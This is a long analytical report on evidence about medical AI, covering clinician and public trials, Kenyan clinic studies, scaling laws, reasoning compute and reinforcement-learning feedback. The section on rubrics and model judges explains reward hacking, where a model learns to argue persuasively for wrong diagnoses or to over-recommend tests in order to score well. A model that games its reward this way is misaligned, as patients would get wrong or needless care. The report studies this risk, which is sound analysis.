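A model that does well alone may still add little to a doctor's work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomised studies that scored doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone. The third scored them by the share of cases in which the top ten suggestions included the right diagnosis.

| Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
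|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Patient management, 5 cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 302 published cases | Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The model outscored the doctors in all three studies, but how much it helped them varied. With its help, doctors scored 2 points higher in the small diagnosis study, where GPT-4 led by 18 points. They scored 7.3 points higher in both the management study, where the model led by 8, and the larger diagnosis study, where it led by 14.7. These differences might come from the tasks, the doctors' habits or the choice of cases, which matters a lot when there are only five or six. Still, the size of a model's lead over doctors is a poor guide to how much it will help them.

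The more recent studies on the list compare models with doctors. In 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19 primary care doctors consulted by text with actors, who could share skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. The model included the right diagnosis in its top three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the doctors. A fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash produced appropriate management plans for 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for doctors. OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients and reached the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors.

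These results are better evidence of clinical ability than an examination score, because the cases were longer and several required the model to ask questions. The doctors were probably at a disadvantage in the consultations with actors, since they had to type in an unfamiliar chat window and couldn't examine anyone. None of these comparisons measured whether patients got better.

### Members of the public using chatbots

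People without medical training may benefit even less from a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the person would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

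When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

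The transcripts show where the performance went.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. Often it lacked the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants had left out necessary information in their first message. Only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

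At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants lacked the knowledge to choose among them, and their final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

Benchmark scores did little to predict this. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Because simulated patients are cheap and widely used, these results are an important reason for caution about tests that rely on them.

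The participants weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or question the chatbot more persistently. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, for which a web search already works quite well. A model might improve more on web search for a rare disease.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model during real visits. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who had a version of the tool built on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was a partner in the study and supplied the model, so it had an interest in the result.

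A later trial also measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). According to ReachMD, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients independently, much as nurse practitioners do, to work with or without the tool. The model was from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

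Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool found that its users wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatments. But epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these users' patients and 2.0% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate, and no serious adverse event was linked to the tool.

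Treatment failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a benefit from the tool. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. Allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician would widen it. If treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 85,000 patients, almost nine times as many as the trial had.

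Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told WNYC that the tool had prompted her to check an infant more carefully. She heard a heart murmur that she thought she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding the defect could change the child's life without affecting the number of treatment failures counted within 14 days. This is only one case, but a study with longer follow-up could show how often this happens.

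The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Until there are more such trials, the best evidence of benefit is that models improve some clinicians' decisions.

### Do outdated models explain the weak results?

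Developers have since released stronger models than any tested in these studies with doctors, patients and the public. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when GPT-4o was far behind the best models. Their results may therefore no longer hold.

Some older findings don't hold for newer models. In 2024, open models were much worse than doctors at diagnosing abdominal pain from hospital records, but by 2026 several did about as well. Scores on patient management have risen even more. GPT-4 scored 43.7% in the study of management decisions, and o1 scored 89% in a later experiment. Doctors scored 35.7% in the first and 34% in the second, so the two tests were probably about equally difficult.

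Newer models still do worse on unfamiliar questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both 2026 models, each lost about 15 points on Mercor's new set, whatever the cause. It is also unclear whether the public would now do better with a chatbot. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing information, which could recover much of what participants left out. But OpenAI's comparison with physicians didn't measure what users decided to do after reading the replies.

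In 2024, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most half as many participants named one. As a rough estimate, if a new model mentioned one in 95% of conversations and people used its answers equally well, no more than about 48% of them would name one. That would be a large improvement, but more than half would still fail to name a relevant condition. A model that made fewer wrong suggestions and explained its reasons better might help much more, but we can't know without testing it on people.

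In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects models to keep improving, but he thinks the decisive test for tools that advise patients is real-world triage, where he gives human clinicians the advantage for now. Such a test need not take years, since Bean and colleagues collected all their data in eight weeks. Their ten scenarios could be reused to test a current model.

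## What more computation, data and reasoning time add

The usual argument for continued gains assumes that developers will keep using more computation and data to train models, and more computation for each answer. It also assumes that these inputs lower a model's error in predicting text, that better text prediction makes a model more capable in general, and that a more capable model is better at medicine. Any of these premises could fail while the others hold, and the medical evidence supports some much better than others.

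### How prediction error falls as training grows

Developers measure prediction error with the loss. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average over text the model hasn't trained on. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, its data or its training computation. The usual form is a power law:

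L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training computation, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty the reading that follows "her blood pressure was".

Suppose E is 1.5, A is 1.0, α is 0.1 and today's computation counts as 1.

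| Computation | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.794 | 2.294 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 2.131 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 2.001 | 0.130 |

Every tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, so halving that loss takes about a thousand times today's computation. Going from 100 to 1,000 units of computation takes a hundred times as much extra computation as going from 1 to 10, but lowers the loss by only 63% as much.

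Under such a law, developers must keep multiplying computation to keep lowering the loss, unless they find better methods. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation helps as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

### Whether the inputs will keep growing

New generations of chips should keep training computation growing fairly steadily until about 2028. Data is a bigger problem because the supply of good public text is limited. Developers can train on the same text several times or have models write new material, but neither fully replaces fresh text. Most patient records are private, which makes medical data even harder to get.

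Progress from pretraining may be fairly gradual, but it hasn't slowed, though some people thought at the end of 2024 that it was slowing. A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee progress in medicine, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. A model could become far better at predicting computer code without learning anything new about pancreatitis.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

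A smooth fall in loss doesn't produce an equally smooth rise in test scores. Suppose an examination has 1,000 questions with four options each. A model guesses at each question until its loss is low enough for it to work out the answer. Most questions are moderately difficult, a few are very easy and a few are very hard.

| Loss | Questions the model can work out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 | 26.5% |
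| 2.4 | 100 | 32.5% |
| 2.3 | 350 | 51.3% |
| 2.2 | 700 | 77.5% |
| 2.1 | 920 | 94.0% |
| 2.0 | 980 | 98.5% |

The loss falls by the same amount in every row, but the score rises by 6 points at first, by 26 in the middle and by 4.5 at the end. Plotted on a chart, the scores form an S-shaped curve. Someone who saw only part of the table might conclude that the test was too hard for language models (from the first two rows) or that progress was ending (from the last two).

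Results from *Medmarks*, which tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, are consistent with this pattern. On an easy test of medical codes, large models averaged 94.5% and the smallest models 41.4%, a gap of 53 points. On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, they averaged about 29% and 15%, a gap of 14 points. The researchers took the smaller gap as a sign that size brings diminishing returns on extremely difficult tasks, but the models may have been near the bottom of the curve. Stronger models have since scored about 80% on MedXpertQA's image questions, so the low scores probably didn't reflect a lasting limit.

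In *Medmarks*, larger models usually did better overall. It ranks models by win rate, or how often each does better than the others. On tasks with checkable answers, the average win rate rose from 0.373 for the smallest class to 0.546 for large open models and 0.645 for the leading companies' proprietary models.

However, larger models did not always do better. Qwen3 4B Thinking, which has 4 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.483, compared with 0.453 for Jamba2 Mini, which has 52 billion. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the larger models' advantage came from size alone.

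General ability has recently been rising faster, although lower pretraining loss may not be the main reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well the curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models such as o1. Gains from reasoning could continue even if pretraining slowed, or stop while pretraining loss was still falling.

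### Models trained on coded patient records

Some of the most controlled medical experiments on scale use patient-record models, which read a patient's history as a sequence of codes, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a prescription for metformin and a blood test result. The models learn to predict missing or future entries. Their design is similar to a language model's, but they can't discuss a patient's symptoms or explain a treatment, so the results don't apply directly to chatbots. The experiments are still useful because researchers can vary the model's size and the number of patients and see what each contributes.

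Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of such models, called Comet, on the records of 118 million patients. The loss followed power laws for computation, data and model size. Predictions also improved from the smallest version (62 million parameters) to the largest (1 billion). Over 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained separately for each task. It did worse than those models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in patients treated for high cholesterol, though its larger versions still did better than its smaller ones. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, led the work and has a commercial interest in it.

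In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) used records from far fewer patients, about 900,000, to train RAVEN, a model that predicts what doctors will record at a patient's next visit. They trained more than 80 versions, each until it stopped improving on patients held out of training, which took 10 to 20 passes through the same records.

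They then tested how well RAVEN predicted seven conditions, including dementia and heart failure, up to five years ahead. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many patients | 0.723 | 0.752 |
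| From 0.69 million to 2.81 million parameters | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| From 2.81 million to 144 million parameters | 0.748 | 0.752 |

The last fiftyfold increase in parameters added only 0.004, and even larger models did no better or slightly worse. The tenfold increase in patients added 0.029. The researchers also tripled the model's size for that comparison, but the extra patients probably account for most of the gain, because size alone made so little difference in this range.

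A model that is too large for its data can memorise the patients it has seen instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Comet still benefited from a billion parameters, perhaps because it was trained on data from about 130 times as many patients as RAVEN. However, its largest version also went through its data about eleven times.

A larger model with a lower loss may be no better at a particular task. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) trained five models on records from 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals.

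| Parameters | Pretraining loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 8.22 | 14 hours |
| 4.7 million | 7.88 | 25 hours |
| 11 million | 6.10 | 54 hours |
| 32 million | 5.93 | 107 hours |
| 101 million | 5.74 | 232 hours |

The researchers then trained each model further to predict events in the following year. For new diagnoses of high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, one of the two largest models did best. For new prescriptions of amlodipine (for blood pressure) and pregabalin (for nerve pain), the model with 11 million parameters did best. Another 178 hours of training lowered the loss but didn't improve these predictions.

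Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescribing follows guidelines, so a fairly small model can learn its patterns. Another possible explanation is that their loss adds together the errors in predicting diagnoses, medicines and patients' ages, so it can fall without any improvement on medicines. They also used at most 1,000 labelled patients for the further training, which may have been too few for a larger model to show an advantage. In any case, a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a gain on every medical task.

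### More training on one medical task

Language models can also improve a lot with further training on a single medical task. In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. The model initially got 33.4% of 2,452 test cases right. Training on worked examples raised this to 42.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.6%. During reinforcement learning, a copy of the original model kept writing new questions based on medical literature, and another copy graded the answers.

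In this last stage, accuracy rose by about 3.9 points for every 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 325 hours of work for one Nvidia B200 chip. A straight line fitted the results better than a curve with diminishing returns, but the trend can't stay straight for long, because at that rate the model would reach 100% after about 4,000 more chip-hours. The researchers may have observed the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve.

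More computation helped only when it came with new questions. As with RAVEN, repeated training on the same material eventually stopped helping. When Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the original labelled cases alone, accuracy peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 13.3%. With a fixed set of 15,000 questions written in advance, accuracy peaked at 44.1% and fell to 35.9%.

Size mattered less than training here. Training raised the score of a model with 9 billion parameters from 26.1% to 48.8%, far above the larger model's score before training. Both trained models also beat every version of GPT-5.6 tested, the best of which scored 39.9%. But GPT-5.6 had no special training for this task, while the two smaller models were trained on data from other patients at the same hospital. They may have learned how that hospital records diagnoses as well as more about rare diseases.

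### More time to answer

Developers can also increase inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Moderate amounts of extra reasoning often help. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 2.7 points on MedQA when it could reason before answering. In *Medmarks*, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did better on almost every benchmark at high reasoning effort than at medium. The larger model's win rate rose from 0.577 to 0.587.

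Dai and colleagues tested how reasoning affects the diagnosis of rare diseases by running GPT-5.6 with and without it. The highest reasoning effort raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for Luna, the cheapest version, 4.8 for Terra and 5.3 for Sol, the most expensive. It also increased the cost 7 to 18 times. At that effort, Luna scored 39.9% and Sol 38.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Sol cost nearly twelve times as much as Luna, with no sign in these results that it diagnosed better.

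How a model uses the extra computation also matters. Dai and colleagues tried several methods with their 27-billion-parameter model before its special training, when it scored 33.2%. Taking the most common of five answers raised the score to 34.6%. Having the model criticise and revise its own diagnosis lowered the score to 27.6%, and giving the model passages from a medical database made almost no difference.

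The largest study of this question is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, use far more computation than testers usually allow. Each model could submit an answer, then improve it or try again, and its best answer so far counted.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Larger limit | Average gain |
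|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

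HealthBench Hard had the largest proportional increase in budget but one of the two smallest gains. It was also the only one of these benchmarks on which every model's score had levelled off within the usual limit. On TerminalBench, all six models' scores were still rising at the larger limit.

When the models received no feedback on their answers, every HealthBench run ended because the model had started repeating itself, long before it reached the limit of 10 million tokens per question.

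The weak result makes sense for HealthBench, where the model has no tools and can't ask the patient anything. A model working on a mathematics problem can run a calculation, find a mistake and try another approach. On HealthBench, even with more time, it still can't know a child's weight if the parent didn't mention it, or which of several sensible points a physician put on the list of criteria. The result may also reflect the model judge, GPT-4o mini, or the software that ran the test. An agent with access to patient records could use extra time to request another result or check a dose, but the study included no medical tasks of that kind.

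Several separate attempts seemed to help much more than one long one. The researchers counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 38%. When they split the same budget among ten attempts, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. A threshold can make a small change look large, since raising an answer's score from 37% to 39% turns a failure into a success. This may partly explain why choosing the best of several answers barely helped in the Cura 1T project. The method also requires a way to tell which answer is best, such as the benchmark's physician-written criteria, which a patient wouldn't have.

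### General models against specialised ones

The evidence that general ability carries over to medicine is fairly good. In Kim and Yoon's analysis, models' scores on school arithmetic predicted their clinical results almost as well as their MedQA scores did. Comparing general models with products built for doctors tests this more directly.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, made this comparison in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another reference tool for clinicians. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence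 and 61.3% for UpToDate.

The HealthBench scores are much higher than those OpenAI reports for newer models, so the researchers must have used different questions or scoring. The scores are useful only for comparing the five systems with one another, and even that comparison has problems. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers said contamination might have affected the general models' scores. Another problem is that three AI models judged the answers.

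Oermann and colleagues added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians in response to reviewers. Three physicians from a group of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again scored higher. This is the best evidence in the study, since contamination is less likely and people judged the answers. But the physicians rated clarity and completeness as well as correctness and safety, which may have favoured the more fluent, conversational general models.

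Both companies rejected the findings. UpToDate said the sample was small and nobody could reproduce the study because the researchers had published only some of the questions. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and it had refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. Neither this study nor a later preprint settles which product is better. The preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped to collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

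The comparison also can't show whether medical training is worthwhile, because the products may differ in their underlying models, how they search for evidence and how long their answers are. *Medmarks* tests this better because it compares medical models with the general models they came from.

| General model | Medical version | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
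| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Three of the four medical versions did better than their base models on tasks with checkable answers. Part of Baichuan-M2's gain may come from learning to reason, which its base model didn't do. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base on these tasks but better on open-ended ones, where its win rate was 0.568 and its base's was 0.516.

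These results are compatible with general models beating medical products. Medical training can improve a given model, but a newer general model may soon catch up. Qwen3 30B, a general model one generation newer than Baichuan-M2's base, had a win rate of 0.559 on tasks with checkable answers, just ahead of Baichuan-M2's 0.552. Baichuan-M2 still led on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413. A company that builds a medical model therefore has to repeat the medical training on newer base models to keep its advantage. A medical product's standing against general models can also change quickly. OpenEvidence's Darwin, released three months after the *Nature Medicine* study, scored 100% on MedQA.

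Specialised training helps more clearly when a task depends on data that general models have rarely seen. Gao and colleagues gave MedGemma 27B written versions of the patient histories that RAVEN received as codes. For predictions two years ahead, MedGemma's average AUROC was 0.659 and RAVEN's was 0.780, although RAVEN has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

Such gains may not extend to other medical work. The training that raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on rare diseases by 18.2 points slightly lowered its length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, from 29.1% to 28.0%. A version trained with reinforcement learning but without the worked examples scored 30.3%. A hospital that wanted both better diagnoses and better written advice would have to test for each separately.

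## Whether medicine gives models enough feedback to learn from

The launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows a much larger gain in mathematics than in health over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 60.5% to 63.4% on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra gained 86% of the points its predecessor had missed in mathematics and 7% of those it had missed in health.

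Better feedback in mathematics could explain the difference. Developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of mathematics problems and reward the right answers, because software can check them. They can't do the same for a doctor's decision to reassure a worried patient, because no software can check whether it was right. If recent gains came largely from training on checkable answers, and much clinical judgement can't be checked by software, progress in medicine should lag behind progress in mathematics and coding.

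### How much one release table can show

Two tests and one step between models are weak evidence for this argument. Other rows in the table from OpenAI fit it less well.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
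| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% | 26% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' queries | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

DeepSWE scores changed even less than HealthBench Professional scores, although code is among the easiest things to check automatically. Comparing different models can also reverse the contrast. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while HealthBench Professional scores rose by 8.7 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

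The contrast could have other explanations. HealthBench Professional may have a much lower ceiling than a mathematics test because physicians disagree about what a good reply contains. Developers' priorities may also matter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional work, and its score on AutomationBench, a test of such work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. Only the health score is adjusted for length. The adjustment lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by about 3.5 points, but it reduced the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol only if GPT-6 Astra's answers were longer.

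### How a checked answer trains a model

A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check of whether an answer is right. In the method that Dai and colleagues used for rare diseases, the model writes eight answers to each task. Each answer receives a reward, r, and the software compares it with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

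Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model calculates a child's dose eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

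If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. It learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time, so developers need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty. They also need correct reference answers, because training against a wrong reference dose teaches the model to give that dose.

Mathematics and programming meet both needs well, and Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in those two fields. It noted that developers had deliberately targeted them and that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The measure that showed no acceleration tested models without outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on. But it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

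### What software can check in medicine

Software can check some medical answers, such as a dose, a kidney function estimate, the answer to an examination question or whether a patient's record contains an order. Of the 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks*, 19 have answers that software can check. Eight of the 30 come with separate training questions, which developers can use directly for reinforcement learning.

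Models that do well on checkable medical tasks don't always do well on open-ended ones. In *Medmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the checkable tasks but eighth of the 12 models tested on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second. GPT-5 mini was one of the judges for most of the open-ended tasks and may have favoured models from its own family, so the open-ended ranking is only suggestive.

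A diagnosis is harder to check than a dose. A model's answer can be compared with the diagnosis code in the hospital's records, but the model may describe the right disease in different words. "Cardiac amyloidosis" and "amyloid deposits in the heart muscle" mean the same thing, and a program that looks for an exact match would reject one of them. The code also records what the hospital concluded, which may be wrong.

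Software can check even less of what a doctor decides after the diagnosis. Whether a frail patient should stop a medicine depends on how she weighs a longer life against dizziness and falls. Two doctors could reasonably give her different advice, and her medical record may never show which advice was better.

### Rubrics and model judges as rewards

Developers can still train models on such tasks by having another model grade the answers. This judge can compare an answer with a reference or check it against a list of physicians' criteria, and its score becomes the reward. Dai and colleagues used a weighted average of a judge's score and automatic checks.

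| What earns the reward | Weight | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference answer | 0.20 | Software |
| Final answer in the required format | 0.20 | Software |
| Similarity to the reference text | 0.05 | Software |
| Names the same disease | 0.10 | Judge |
| Gives the same level of detail | 0.05 | Judge |
| Quality of the answer, from 1 to 5 | 0.25 | Judge |
| Quality of the reasoning, from 1 to 5 | 0.15 | Judge |

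The judge controls 55% of the reward, so a right answer in unusual words can earn most of the points, but a wrong answer can also earn a good deal. A model that names the wrong disease in the required format earns 0.20 for the format and 0.05 for the lowest answer grade, before counting any points for text similarity. If the judge rates the reasoning highly, the model earns another 0.15, for a total of 0.40.

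The comparison within each group can make this a serious problem. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but the judge scores the reasoning 5 in four of them and 3 in the other four. Their rewards are 0.40 and 0.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if a simple check had marked four answers right and four wrong. The model would learn to argue more persuasively for wrong diagnoses. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better.

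Rubrics can encourage a subtler version of this. Dai and colleagues give an example from HealthBench Professional about a 52-year-old woman with diabetes and three hours of chest tightness. Her troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle injury, had risen from 7 to 11 nanograms per litre in two hours, just under the upper limit of 12. The physician's criteria gave 10 points for recommending a third troponin test and took away 9 for confidently calling her low-risk. The original model told the physician to send her home and scored −90%. A version they had trained on rare diseases recommended the test and scored 100%.

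The second answer is clearly better for this patient. But a model trained on many rubrics like this might learn that recommending another test nearly always raises its score, because physicians write more criteria about missing tests than about unnecessary ones. It would then score well while recommending repeat blood tests and overnight stays for healthy people. Developers could reduce the risk by including cases where the best advice is to do nothing.

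Training can work even when the judges are imperfect. An independent audit found that 16% of the questions the model wrote for its own training were invalid. Accuracy still improved in every group of diseases, and for blood and immune disorders it rose from 33.2% to 74.0%. A language model also judged these final results, but it compared each diagnosis with a fixed reference, which leaves less room for persuasive writing to raise the score.

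Judges may also get better as models do. *Medmarks* reports that some newer judges could correct poor reference answers. It describes this as both a benefit and a problem, since a judge that overrides the reference can also be wrong. If the judge and the model learned the same mistake from similar text, training would reinforce it.

### Learning from what happens to patients

Patient outcomes could in principle provide better feedback than any judge. If a model advised sending someone home and she had a heart attack that week, the advice was probably bad. But outcomes arrive slowly, and most patients recover whatever the advice. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients within 14 days. A reward based on those failures would have about a thirteenth of the variance of a reward from a task the model gets right half the time (0.02 × 0.98 compared with 0.5 × 0.5).

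The training method above also needs several attempts at the same task. A model can try a mathematics problem eight times, but a patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody learns how other treatments would have worked. Developers can use simulated patients instead, though in the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

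Patient records are biased because doctors treat the people they are most worried about. Suppose doctors see 1,000 people with chest pain and admit the 200 at highest risk. Without treatment, 40 of the 200 would have had a heart attack, but treatment prevents 30 of these. The recorded heart attack rate is then 5%, when it would have been 20% without treatment. A model trained on these outcomes could rate such patients as fairly low-risk and recommend sending them home.

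Records can also contain clues that come too late to help a doctor. An antibiotic prescription may show that a doctor already suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A model that relies on the prescription will look accurate on old records but give little early warning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis tool from Epic that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool was not a language model, but a language model trained on similar records could fail in the same way.

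### Who can use the records

Written medical knowledge is plentiful. Dai and colleagues collected 57 million passages and question-answer pairs from eight public sources, including almost 24 million passages from abstracts of medical papers. Patient cases with confirmed diagnoses are much scarcer, because most records are private and a specialist has to read each one to confirm the diagnosis.

Restrictions on access also slow testing. *Medmarks* uses only open data, partly because an earlier set of tests, MedHELM, relies largely on private datasets, so outside researchers can't repeat the work. Similar restrictions kept Hager and colleagues from testing the strongest models of 2024.

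This limit is mostly legal and commercial, so it could loosen quickly. Epic has already trained models on the records of 118 million patients. An agreement between a large hospital group and a frontier model developer could provide far more cases than any public dataset, although the outcome data would still be delayed and biased.

### How disagreement limits a score

Physicians often disagree, and their disagreement lowers the highest score a model can reach. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each physician independently chooses the right one with probability q. Two physicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, A, is:

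A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q, and assuming that physicians are right more often than not, gives:

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If one physician's answers serve as the reference, a model that is always right will score q on average. Using the majority answer of three physicians instead raises that average.

| Rate at which two physicians agree | Ceiling with one physician's answers | Ceiling with the majority of three |
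|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% |

In its review of MedQA, Google removed at most 6.7% of questions as faulty when all three physicians had to agree, but up to 20.9% when two were enough. So on as many as one question in seven, two physicians saw a fault that the third did not. Physicians probably disagree more about open-ended advice than about these examination questions, which are supposed to have one right answer.

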